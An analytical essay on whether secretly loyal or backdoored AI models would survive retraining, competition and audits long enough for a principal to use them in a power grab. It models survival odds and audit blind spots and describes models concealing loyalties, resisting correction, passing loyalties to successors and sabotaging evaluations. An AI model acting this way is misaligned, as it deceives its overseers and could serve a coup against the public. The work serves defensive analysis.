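# Whether hidden control over AI systems would decay or be exposed before it is used

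## What latent AI control is and why some doubt it would last

Latent control over AI systems is a secret ability to direct them that someone sets up in advance and leaves unused until a chosen moment. Suppose an executive at a leading AI developer arranges for the company's next model to be secretly loyal to him, then does nothing for three years. The model passes its safety tests, sells well, and helps to build its successor, which has the same loyalty. Meanwhile the armed forces hand drones and logistics over to the company's systems, and ministries come to rely on them for payments and personnel files. When a disputed election paralyses the government, the executive gives an instruction, and systems the state can no longer do without begin to work for him. This example is invented, but its outline follows a scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought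 of how a small group could use AI to seize power.

The weak point of such a plan is the three years of waiting. During that time the company retrains the model and eventually replaces it, rivals bid for the same government contracts, and auditors and colleagues have time to notice that something is wrong. Some people therefore doubt that the control would still exist, or still matter, when the executive tried to use it.

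### The basic terms

The executive in the story is the principal, the person or group whom the hidden behaviour serves. Hidden behaviour means any undisclosed disposition that someone has deliberately put into a model. Training can also leave a model with aims that nobody intended. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an online article on AI systems that feign good behaviour while pursuing other ends, sorts their motives by origin (deliberate or accidental) and separately by content. An accidental motive has no principal and so gives nobody latent control.

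A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a set signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a date, or some feature of the environment where the model runs. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) models a backdoored system as drawing its actions from a malicious distribution when the trigger is present (T = 1) and from an ordinary one when it is absent (T = 0). A tester who never produces the trigger therefore sees only the ordinary system. The trigger does nothing to a clean model, and the person who supplies it need not be the person who planted the behaviour. A principal could therefore lose exclusive control if somebody else learned the signal, even though the backdoor remained intact.

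*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a machine-learning conference paper, defines a secret loyalty roughly as a hidden behaviour that advances a principal's interests and that nobody has disclosed to developers, auditors or users. Its examples of principals include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. A summary of the same work, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, describes how loyalties vary in the range of situations that activate them and in how much freedom the model has to choose what to do. At one extreme, the loyalty is a backdoor that serves somebody, with one password producing one fixed output. At the other, the model assesses every interaction for chances to help its principal and chooses its own means. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) uses the term "narrow secret loyalty" for cases between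 these extremes, where a model favours a particular principal under a private condition and is otherwise an ordinary assistant.

An attacker who installs a backdoor fixes the behaviour at training time, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, so one who intends to wait would have to guess years ahead what will be useful. An attacker who instils a broad loyalty fixes only a goal, and the model works out in each situation what would serve it. This flexibility probably makes the loyalty easier to detect. The same article suggests that a broad loyalty takes considerably more training data to instil than a simple backdoor does, which gives data filters more to catch, and that a model which keeps judging whether to act may leave traces of that reasoning even when it does nothing. Both points are conjectures that experiments have not yet settled.

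Activation is the moment when the principal uses latent control openly or decisively. This is narrower than the usage in much of the technical literature, where the word covers any occasion on which a hidden behaviour appears. A principal who privately checks that a trigger still works takes a risk, but the check is not activation in this sense.

### Why a plotter would wait

Control over a model is of little use until people trust the model with power. Matsuoka attributes this limit to the software around the model, which determines what the model can access, so an agent without write permission cannot delete protected data, whatever hidden rule it follows. A secretly loyal assistant that drafts letters can do little more than slant its advice. The same loyalty could do more harm in a system that directs drones or approves payments, and governments have begun to give AI systems this kind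 of power. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that frontier models, the most capable of their time, already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support operational targeting.

Writers on the subject place the real danger later still. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) places it when AI systems match human experts at AI research and development. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an online essay, names three thresholds, any of which might be enough: automating that research, superhuman persuasion, and meaningful control of robots or other physical systems. Its author expects a secretly loyal AI to behave well for a long time and act only when it has the leverage to entrench its principal, since acting earlier would risk exposure for little gain.

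An attacker can delay installing control as well as using it. The same essay predicts that attackers will not install a loyalty until AI systems can train their own successors. If that is right, the loyalty might stay hidden for much less than the three years in the story, which somewhat weakens any doubt that depends on elapsed time. But if an attacker installs a loyalty sooner, the compromised model is unlikely to be the one in use when the stakes are highest.

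### How developers make and change a model

A language model is, in physical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Developers set the weights in stages. Pre-training is the first and largest: the weights start out random, and the developer adjusts them over a very large body of text until the model can predict how passages continue. Further training then turns this raw predictor into a usable product. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples, safety training, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights towards the attempts that score well. (Further training can also mean, more broadly, whatever training comes after someone has put in a hidden behaviour.)

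A developer releases a model by letting customers use it, usually through the developer's own servers, where the developer can keep changing the weights. Some developers publish the weights instead, and then cannot recall the copies. A developer retires a model by withdrawing it from service. Turnover is the replacement of one deployed model by another, and a successor is a later model from the same developer.

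A developer can make a successor by training an existing model further or by training a new one from scratch, and the version number does not always show which. With further training, a hidden behaviour stored in the existing weights remains unless the new training removes it. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights, so nothing in the old weights carries over directly.

Hidden control may still carry over indirectly if the old model helped make the new one. This is why automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train the next AI systems, matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write research code, generate and filter pre-training data, and supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic, one of the largest developers, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company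 merged as of November 2026. It also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These are the company's own figures, and people there still set the broad direction and make the consequential decisions, but the figures show that AI now helps make even successors trained from scratch.

### The three doubts

The doubt about decay is that retraining and replacing models would erase the hidden behaviour before anyone used it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical year-long training run in which an attacker intervenes in the ninth month. The remaining three months of legitimate training might remove the loyalty. An attacker could not avoid this by waiting until training ends, because developers keep training their models after release. This doubt assumes that training aimed at other things also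 removes dispositions it does not target, and that successors do not inherit their predecessors' dispositions. The first assumption is open to challenge, at least for safety training, because *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, found backdoors that survived it.

A second reason for doubt is competition among developers. If a ministry buys from several developers, a loyalty hidden in one developer's model affects only part of the ministry's work, and the other models can check its output. The same essay argues that secret loyalties should be uncorrelated across companies, because each exists only where a particular principal managed to install it. This argument assumes that rivals stay close in capability, that customers rely on several developers, and that no principal installs loyalties at more than one. According to the essay, one company will more likely than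 not pull ahead, which would leave no peer to check against. Even if rivals stay close, customers have no reason to leave a supplier over a loyalty they have not discovered, though they may leave one whose model openly favours somebody.

The third reason for doubt is exposure. The longer the preparation lasts, the more people might talk and the more audits might uncover the plan. This assumes that the chance of discovery accumulates, which it does if inspectors keep trying new methods with better access, but much less if they repeat a test the model has already passed. An audit may be black-box, using only the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box, also using its internal workings, its training data or both. In a January 2026 note that it described as rough, Forethought judged that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time but might fail as models became better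 at hiding secrets. Later that year, Lamerton and Roger built small models whose narrow loyalties mostly escaped such audits, so the first part of that judgement may already be too optimistic.

### Different principals face different obstacles

Each doubt may hold for one principal but not another, because principals differ in what they can access and for how long. Even insiders at a developer, who all have legitimate access, differ in this way. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. An executive with these powers might renew a hidden loyalty whenever turnover threatened it, so decay would be less of a problem for him than for any other principal. Competition would be a bigger problem, since he has no authority outside his company. A junior engineer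 works directly with training data and weights and draws less attention, but has little say over which model the company deploys and loses access on changing jobs.

A state's agent may be a recruited employee or a team of hackers. States have money and patience, and could in principle place people at several developers, which would weaken the protection that competition offers. How far states could take this is guesswork. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at frontier companies by the time those companies automate AI research, but considers it unlikely that one principal would penetrate all of them. Banerjee and Aarne write that the risk of others tracing the operation back to them restrains states, since this would harm diplomatic relations and might bring retaliation.

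The outside attacker has no access and can only place text where developers may collect it for pre-training. That can be enough for a simple backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). But the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering, and it is unclear whether this route could produce anything as elaborate as a broad loyalty. The attack may also fail each time a developer trains a new model from scratch, so decay is a major concern. Exposure by colleagues is unlikely because a lone attacker needs none.

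Opinions differ on which of these deserves the most attention. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, whereas Forethought's 2025 report regarded the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger. The rankings differ somewhat in scope, since the first covers every kind of tampering, including sabotage, and the second covers only secret loyalties that might end in a seizure of power.

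### What the public record contains

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which hidden control was installed, stayed quiet for a long period and was then activated. Matsuoka looked for a closely related sequence, in which a dormant rule spreads through many AI agents and a later signal sets off destruction, and found no instance in evidence up to 5 August 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that in November Microsoft had not seen attackers use the type of backdoor its researchers had just demonstrated.

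Parts of this sequence have happened. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. That July, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Whether or not it was deliberate, a widely used product was deferring to one person without disclosing it. Nobody appears to have been trying to hide this, so its discovery is a poor guide to how quickly a concealed loyalty would be found.

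The lack of a complete case is weak evidence in either direction. A plotter who is waiting for AI systems to gain more power would not have acted yet, and an implant that has stayed hidden would not be in the record. The doubts therefore have to be judged on indirect evidence: the arguments of writers on AI power grabs, experiments in which researchers plant hidden behaviours and then try to remove or find them, observations of how developers replace deployed models and who depends on those models, and the records of secret programmes and intrusions that stayed hidden for years. Matsuoka's useful rule for grading such material is that a laboratory result supports only the link in the chain that it tested. A chain made entirely of such links is still a constructed scenario until somebody observes the whole of it.

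## How the chance of remaining in place and unnoticed falls with time

The doubts about decay and exposure both concern risks that build up during the wait, and a short formula combines them:

chance of remaining in place and unnoticed = r^n × (1 − q)^m × e^(−ht)

The behaviour survives each round of further training with chance r, and there are n rounds. Each audit finds it with chance q and misses it with chance 1 − q, and there are m audits. The last factor accounts for leaks, where h is the hazard of a leak per year and t is the wait in years.

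The training factor is a product because the behaviour has to survive every round. If half of hidden behaviours survive each round, a quarter survive two and an eighth survive three. The definition of a round is a convention. A year of small weekly updates might change a model no more than one large update, so a value of r is meaningful only if we specify how much training a round contains. Turnover also counts as a round, though its r may be very different, especially if the developer trains the successor from scratch.

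Audits work the same way, except that a behaviour can pass one audit and still be there for the next. Leaks can happen on any day, so the formula treats them as a steady risk. At h = 0.05, the chance of a leak on a given day is about 0.05/365, and multiplying together the chances of no leak on each day for t years gives e^(−ht). At that rate, about 95% of secrets last one year and 90% last two. A constant h is a simplification, because the risk presumably grows with the number of people who know, as it does in the physicist David Grimes's model of how conspiracies fail.

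### A worked example

Suppose a principal waits two years, during which the developer further trains and audits the model every two months. The values r = 0.5, n = 12, q = 0.1, m = 12, h = 0.05 and t = 2 are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves. The training factor is 0.5^12, or 1 in 4,096. The audit factor is 0.9^12, about 0.28, and the leak factor is about 0.90. The chance that the hidden control remains in place and unnoticed is their product, about 1 in 16,000.

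On these numbers the plan would almost certainly fail, mainly because of decay. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of hazards, of which further training accounts for about 86%, audits for 13% and leaks for 1%. The result is therefore very sensitive to r. If r were 0.9, with everything else unchanged, the chance would be about 7%, more than a thousand times higher.

### Some hidden behaviours may last longer than others

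The formula gives every hidden behaviour the same r. Suppose instead that training never affects one behaviour in ten and removes the other nine at the assumed rate. The unaffected one might be a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in training. The chance of surviving twelve rounds is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5^12, or just over 10%. Once audits and leaks are included, the overall chance is about 2.6%, about 400 times the earlier figure.

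The average chance of surviving a single round has risen only from 50% to 55%. Projecting that average over twelve rounds gives a survival chance of 0.55^12, which is less than 0.1%, but the true chance is 10%. Whenever r varies between behaviours, the average of r^n is larger than the average r raised to the power n (Jensen's inequality). A constant r estimated from one round therefore overstates decay over many rounds.

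The cause is selection. Each round removes mostly fragile behaviours, so a growing share of the survivors are durable, even though no individual behaviour has become more durable. In the example, a behaviour has a 55% chance of surviving the first round. One that has survived three rounds has a 74% chance of surviving the next, and one that has survived six has a 94% chance.

In other fields too, a population's hazard can fall over time while each member's stays constant, because the members at higher risk tend to leave first. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe a population in which four-fifths of the initial members have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest have a constant hazard of 0.01. The population's hazard starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 as the high-risk group empties. They suggest that relapse among released prisoners could follow this pattern if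 some have reformed and others have not. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, examined the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jets. In the pooled records, the failure rate appeared to fall over time, but each aircraft's own rate was constant.

A short experiment on hidden behaviours can therefore mislead. A survival rate of 55% after one round fits both a population in which every behaviour has r = 0.55 and the mixture above. Their survival rates differ greatly after twelve rounds, so only repeated rounds can tell them apart.

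Selection for durability does not help a behaviour survive a step that removes all kinds equally well. If the developer replaces the model during the two years with one trained from scratch, and any hidden behaviour, durable or not, has a 10% chance of carrying over, the 2.6% chance falls to about 0.26%. The concern that hidden control would decay before it is used is therefore stronger when the model is replaced than when the same model is trained further, provided that successors seldom inherit hidden behaviour.

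### Audits may share a blind spot

Twelve audits reduce the chance of remaining unnoticed to 0.28 only if each has a fresh chance of finding what the others missed. If all twelve repeat the same test, they count as one, and the audit factor is 0.9. This raises the overall chance to about 8% with the untouched tenth, but only to about 1 in 5,000 without the untouched tenth.

A single property of a behaviour may also defeat both training and audits. For instance, a rare trigger can hide a backdoor from both training and black-box auditors. If the tenth that training never touches were also invisible to every audit, the overall chance would be about 9%, even if the audits were otherwise independent. Multiplying the factors as if they were unrelated would miss this overlap.

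Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. Two pumps that each fail one time in a hundred would fail together one time in ten thousand if their failures were independent, but a shared design or poor maintenance can disable both. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), analysts who neglect such dependence may underestimate the risk. Plant operators often try to rule out a common cause by showing that the backup still works or that its parts are different. The NRC does not accept a working backup as evidence, and looks for common causes in how the plant is run. Audits of a model could likewise use different prompts and still depend on the same access agreement or the same guess about who the principal might be.

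Auditors who rely on AI models to search may get fewer independent checks than they think. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts k judges with average error correlation ρ into k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which gives 2.18 for this panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two of its judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Using different models therefore reduces the overlap in errors but leaves much of it.

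If twelve audits overlapped as much as the judges in these two panels did, they would be equivalent to between two and four independent audits. With the untouched tenth, the overall chance would be between 6% and 7%. This is only a rough guide, because the formula is for the precision of an average vote, not the chance that every audit misses the same thing.

Audit tools bought from several companies may still miss the same things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines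 AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more alike as capability rose. If that continues, better auditing models will also be less independent of one another. However, these studies tested how models answer questions or grade answers, not how they search for hidden loyalties. A black-box audit and an examination of a model's internal workings probably have less in common than two models answering the same exam.

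### Restoring the behaviour adds to exposure

A principal with continuing access can restore the behaviour after training removes it, but each time he does so there is a chance c that somebody notices. If he renews it after every round, (1 − c)^n replaces r^n, which is an improvement only if a renewal is more likely to go unnoticed than the behaviour is to survive a round without help.

He could also renew less often and accept some risk that the behaviour is missing when he needs it. The table below assumes r = 0.5, c = 0.1, twelve rounds of training and evenly spaced renewals. It also assumes that the decisive moment comes without warning, so it may fall at any point between two renewals.

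| Renewals in two years | Nobody notices a renewal | Behaviour is in place when needed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 81% | 33% | 27% |
| 4 | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 6 | 53% | 75% | 40% |
| 12 | 28% | 100% | 28% |

The highest chance of remaining in place here is 40%, and audits and leaks reduce the chance of also remaining unnoticed to about 10%. Renewal therefore raises the chance of both from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 10, a larger improvement than the untouched tenth and the shared blind spot produce together. Renewal works only for a principal who keeps his access for the whole period, as a senior executive might.

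The developer has some influence over c. If logging every change to training data and requiring a second person to approve it brought c to 0.3, none of these schedules would do better than about 16%, before accounting for audits and leaks. But a gap in the logs that hides one renewal may hide all twelve, and c would then apply only once. The table also leaves out that the principal cannot know whether a renewal is necessary without testing the model, and a test may also leave a record.

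### A shorter wait reduces both risks

A shorter wait means fewer training rounds, audits and renewals, and less time for leaks. The next table leaves out renewals, keeps the assumed rates and varies only the length of the wait.

| Wait | Same r for all, independent audits | One in ten untouched, independent audits | One in ten untouched, audits count as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9% | 15% | 19% |
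| 1 year | 0.8% | 6% | 10% |
| 2 years | 0.006% | 2.6% | 8% |
| 3 years | 0.00005% | 1.3% | 8% |

If every behaviour has the same r, each extra year cuts the chance that the hidden control remains in place and unnoticed by a factor of more than a hundred. If a tenth of the behaviours are durable and the audits repeat one another, most of the fall comes in the first six months, and after the first year waiting adds little risk beyond that of a leak. The argument that a long wait defeats the plan therefore depends on which column is closest to reality.

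Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied a similar choice for states that hold secret ways into an enemy's computers. In their model, Persistence is the chance that the means of attack will still work next year if the state does not use it, and Stealth is the chance that it will still work if the state does. The state knows the current stakes but not the future ones, so it has to decide how high the stakes must be before it acts.

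In the paper's main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and using the resource halves its chance of survival. If Persistence is 10%, the best policy is to act at once, however low the stakes. If Persistence is 100%, it is best to wait for stakes of at least 4. The case for waiting is also stronger when Stealth is low or when a few events matter far more than the rest. Both conditions apply to someone who plans to seize power, because the attempt would reveal the hidden control and the right crisis may come only once.

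Whether it makes sense to wait therefore depends largely on persistence. If every behaviour has the same r and audits are independent, persistence is under 1% a year, and a rational principal would act immediately or not at all. With the untouched tenth and the shared blind spot, it is about 10% in the first year and 84% in the second, so a plot becomes less fragile with age, contrary to intuition. A principal who knew that his control had lasted a year would then have good reason to keep waiting.

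### Competition works as a threshold

Competition affects whether the compromised provider holds enough critical systems for the principal's purpose at the moment of activation, so it should not enter the formula as another factor that shrinks with every round. The benefit to the principal is not proportional to the provider's share, because a coup attempted with 30% of the relevant systems either succeeds or fails. Matsuoka treats the spread of a compromised agent similarly, requiring enough reach to cause a given scale of harm rather than access to a single machine.

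The threshold depends on which systems the provider holds as well as how many. A company with a tenth of a government's contracts might be over the threshold if they include the systems that direct the government's drones, while a company with half of the contracts might fall short if they cover only office work. A provider can also cross the threshold within weeks by winning or losing one contract.

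Dominance over a critical supply can last for years if nobody abuses it openly. Axelrod and Iliev discuss how China halted exports of rare earths, metals needed to make electronics and cars, during a dispute with Japan in September 2010. China controlled 97% of world exports, and other countries had been content to close their own mines and buy the cheaper Chinese supply. Japan released the fishing captain at the centre of the dispute within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same pressure again. Buyers did little about their dependence until China exploited it, although everyone could see it. Buyers of AI would have even less warning of a hidden loyalty.

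The threshold gives a provider a reason to wait that the formula leaves out, since a company that is pulling ahead may need years to become indispensable. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that the provider has a 10% chance of being over the threshold after six months and a 50% chance after two years. If r is the same for every behaviour and audits are independent, the combined chance of being over the threshold with the hidden control still in place and unnoticed is about 0.9% after six months and 0.003% after two years, so decay outweighs the benefit of waiting. With the untouched tenth and the shared blind spot, the combined chance is about 1.9% after six months and 4.1% after two years, so waiting is the better plan.

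### Which quantities can be measured

Researchers can estimate r by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and training it further, and they can estimate q by asking auditors to find one. They can also measure how much audits tend to miss the same things by running several on the same set of compromised models and counting how often all of them fail. Developers record the number of training rounds and audits, but outsiders may see only the public releases. A developer could estimate c by making authorised test changes and seeing whether its staff noticed them.

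The proportion of behaviours that are durable is much harder to establish. Laboratory experiments can show that durable behaviours exist, but researchers choose which behaviours to plant, and an attacker may choose differently. After a few rounds, nearly all the surviving behaviours are durable, so this proportion almost determines the chance of survival. If one in a hundred behaviours were durable instead of one in ten, the 8% in the worked example would fall to about 0.8%.

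Leak rates are also uncertain, since the secrets available for study are mostly those that came out. There is better data on a related question, how often software flaws are rediscovered. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study which found that other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of security flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. Secret access that relied on such a flaw would have had Persistence close to 100%. No comparable data exists for hidden loyalties, which, unlike browser flaws, would also have to survive retraining.

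Even for ordinary cyberattacks, some of the quantities in these models are hard to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev think the most pressing need is to learn how to estimate an attack's gains and losses. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, proposed a rival model partly because it has fewer quantities that are hard to measure. Matsuoka declines to multiply chances at all, because the available experiments use incompatible scales and settings. His objection applies to the formula here if anyone uses it as a forecast. The formula is useful for comparing assumptions, and it shows that the answer can move from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 12 with no change in the average audit and only a small change in the average round of training.

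The competition threshold is probably the least certain quantity. Contracts and usage figures can show how much a government depends on one provider, but no case of activation has been documented, so nobody can learn from experience how much dependence would be enough.

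## What writers on AI power grabs argue about decay, competition and exposure

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the survival formula, so writers on AI power grabs argue about them. Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, makes the fullest case for the three doubts in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, published in May 2026. He still expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk, probably within a few years, but argues that they are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which training leaves a model with harmful aims that nobody intended.

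Most of the replies to his argument are in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, which was published a year before his essay. Banerjee thanks Tom Davidson, who worked on that report, as well as Joe Kwon and Alfie Lamerton, who have both published on secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger also thank Davidson and Kwon. Agreement among these writers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently. Matsuoka, who works at a computing research centre in Kobe, comes to the subject from computer security and considers a different threat.

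### Whether a loyalty has to resist correction

Banerjee thinks a secret loyalty is dangerous only if the attacker can instil the loyalty he intends, the model can conceal it, and the model is capable enough and well enough placed to act on it.

His case for decay concerns the first condition. He says frontier models are "never really done training" and concludes that the loyalty has to be incorrigible, meaning that the model resists its developers' attempts to modify it, correct it or shut it down. The attacker therefore has to instill the loyalty and then get the model to preserve it through later training.

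The argument that further training would remove a hidden loyalty works well for loyalties that show in a model's everyday behaviour. Developers adjust a model when its responses score badly, and visibly favouring somebody would probably lower its scores. A loyalty whose trigger never comes up in training may last without the model resisting training, although training for other purposes might still disturb it by accident. An insider who can renew the loyalty also does not need the model to resist.

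Resistance would also be risky for the attacker, because a model that fought every correction would be a nuisance to the people training it. The model would have to recognise and resist only the changes that threatened its loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for somebody in this way, though models may gain these abilities soon. Banerjee wonders whether defenders could also train a model to resist the insertion of loyalties, but he does not know whether this would work.

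Attackers can also instil the wrong loyalty. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants a model to lean subtly towards Kim Jong Un's position on Korean questions. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which people would soon notice. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues more broadly that attackers have to solve a version of the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI system the goals one intends, and that if this problem is very hard it will stop many of them. Banerjee does not expect it to be much of an obstacle, because two experiments have produced loyalties that worked as intended and had no wider effects. But those were narrow loyalties, or simple preferences for one country, and neither experiment tested whether a loyalty could guide a model through years of changing circumstances.

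### How one generation could pass a loyalty to the next

Forethought argues that a secret loyalty could survive the problem of decay because no single model has to keep it for long. Each generation of AI systems can build it into the next. In its scenario, a chief executive first replaces his researchers with AI systems that openly obey him. This step need not be part of a plot. The company might train its AI engineers to follow any lawful instruction, and management might reject stricter ethical limits because they would slow the work. The executive then tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same for its successors, and eventually a secretly loyal generation designs the systems that the armed forces buy.

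After giving the first instruction, the executive has little more to do. In the survival formula, a loyal system that trains its own successor could bring the chance of surviving each round close to 1, because it decides what the round contains. Even so, if each handover had a 90% chance of success, the chance of five in a row succeeding would be only 59%. Forethought's scenarios assume that the AI systems pass the loyalty on faithfully, but a system designing its successor would face the same difficulty as a human attacker in giving a new model one specific goal and checking that it has done so.

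Automation would also shorten the wait. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI systems invent years' worth of technology in months. A principal might then wait through several generations of AI in less than a year, with few human colleagues left to notice anything. There would be less time for a leak and fewer people to cause one, but the loyalty would still have to survive just as many rounds of training. Automated research is therefore more certain to reduce the chance of exposure than the chance of decay, which it reduces only if each generation reliably passes the loyalty to the next.

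Joe Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, argues that defenders have an opportunity because a secret loyalty must be passed on to each new model. A loyal model can help its principal in countless small ways that nobody could list beforehand, but it can reach its successor only by influencing the training data, design decisions, weights or written rules that shape the new model. Developers can restrict and record access to all of these. Kwon adds that such monitoring is useful only if the monitors are trustworthy, and a company that uses its own models to watch its training may have given the job to a compromised system. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar cycle for aims that nobody planted, in which a misaligned system influences its successor's training and sabotages the evaluations that would have revealed the problem.

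Kwon thinks that an attacker who hopes to seize power will almost always need successor models to inherit the compromise, though he allows for exceptions in which a system is already capable enough to act alone. In those cases, defenders could not rely on catching an attempt to influence a successor, but the attacker would have had to compromise a very advanced model directly.

### How the type of loyalty affects durability and detection

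*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, also led by Kwon, classifies loyalties by activation breadth (how widely the loyalty is active) and action breadth (how freely the model chooses what to do). The two can vary separately. One model might behave normally until it receives a password and then obey any order. Another might favour its principal all the time, but only by waiving its usual refusals when a request would benefit him.

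The table below shows what each combination probably implies. These are inferences from the arguments in this section and have not yet been tested together.

| When the loyalty is active | Who chooses the action | Durability | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one signal | The attacker, in advance | Training seldom meets the signal, but the planned action may become useless | Testers have to find the signal or the shortcut it creates |
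| After one signal | The model | Training seldom meets the signal, and the model can adapt to new circumstances | Testers have to find the signal, after which the model's reasoning may reveal its principal |
| All the time | The attacker, in advance | Training often meets the behaviour and may remove it | Testers can compare how the model treats different people |
| All the time | The model | Training may leave it alone if the model behaves well throughout | Signs of reasoning about the principal may appear even when the model does nothing |

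Banerjee worries most about the last three rows. Experiments so far have mostly produced narrow loyalties, so the best evidence concerns the forms that writers on power grabs fear least. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods can produce the broader kinds.

Detection tools designed for ordinary backdoors may not work on the broad forms. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest change to an input that pushes a model towards a given output. If a very small change is enough, somebody may have built a shortcut into the model. Kwon argues that a loyalty that is always active may leave no shortcut to find, because the model judges each situation afresh. But the model must still treat its principal as special in some form, and researchers with access to its internal workings could look for that, though it may be hard to distinguish from ordinary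 knowledge about a famous person.

Long waits are a problem for a secretly loyal model that chooses its own actions. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a principal's interests change, so the model probably needs to hear from him and verify that the messages are his. Defenders could exploit this by impersonating the principal and watching how the model responds. A model loyal to a public figure might learn enough from the news, but one loyal to an obscure employee could not. The loyalties that adapt best over several years may therefore require the most contact, which increases the risk of exposure.

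A commenter on Kwon's article strongly disagreed with his suggestion that a broad loyalty takes more training data to instil than a simple backdoor. The commenter argued that capable models have already learned from human writing who the prominent principals are, what they want, and how people with hidden allegiances behave, so training only has to link some cue to behaviour the model can already produce. Kwon accepted that he had been imprecise about what the model must learn, but maintained that a lasting disposition to pursue somebody's interests in new situations is harder to instil than a fixed response. Neither had tested this experimentally. If the commenter is right, a broad loyalty might leave as little trace in the data as a simple backdoor, which would weaken one reason to expect its exposure.

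### Whether several suppliers would protect a government

Banerjee bases his argument about competition on the claim that secret loyalties are uncorrelated across companies. A government that suspected one company's model could therefore give the same problem to models from three companies and look for discrepancies. Misalignment, by contrast, might affect every company at once, because it is about equally hard for all of them to avoid.

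A dormant loyalty does not affect a model's answers, so comparing them with other answers may reveal nothing before the loyalty activates. Comparison might reveal the loyalty when it activates, but that would help only if somebody could still stop the compromised system. Stopping it in time is more realistic for written advice, which an official can compare with other advice before acting on it, than for armed drones that are already carrying out an order.

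Buying from several companies also makes it more likely that at least one is compromised. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given company has a secret loyalty, independently of the others. Among three companies, the chance that at least one does is about 14%, the chance that at least two do is about 0.7%, and the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000. If a principal needs only one supplier's systems to succeed, buying from three companies instead of one nearly triples the risk. If he needs two, it cuts the risk from 5% to about 0.7%, even on the pessimistic assumption that the compromised companies serve the same person.

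Forethought argues that one supplier's systems might be enough for a coup, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could prevent the rest of the armed forces from intervening. It therefore recommends that governments go further than buying from several companies and divide production so that no single provider's systems could carry out a coup. Forethought also notes that suppliers that look independent may not be. If the makers of a country's drones and its armoured vehicles both use one AI company's models to design their products, those models could compromise both.

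Banerjee recognises that his argument about competition fails in two situations. In the first, a principal compromises every leading company, which he would try to prevent with better security at each. In the second, one company pulls decisively ahead. He expects this because he thinks AI progress will accelerate sharply, and he has no good remedy for it, since antitrust law is an awkward tool against a company that is winning on merit. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies expect that an early advantage could become a lasting lead once models help to build their successors. Companies have an interest in saying this, but it agrees with Forethought's view that a leader could use its advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on rivals or even sabotage them.

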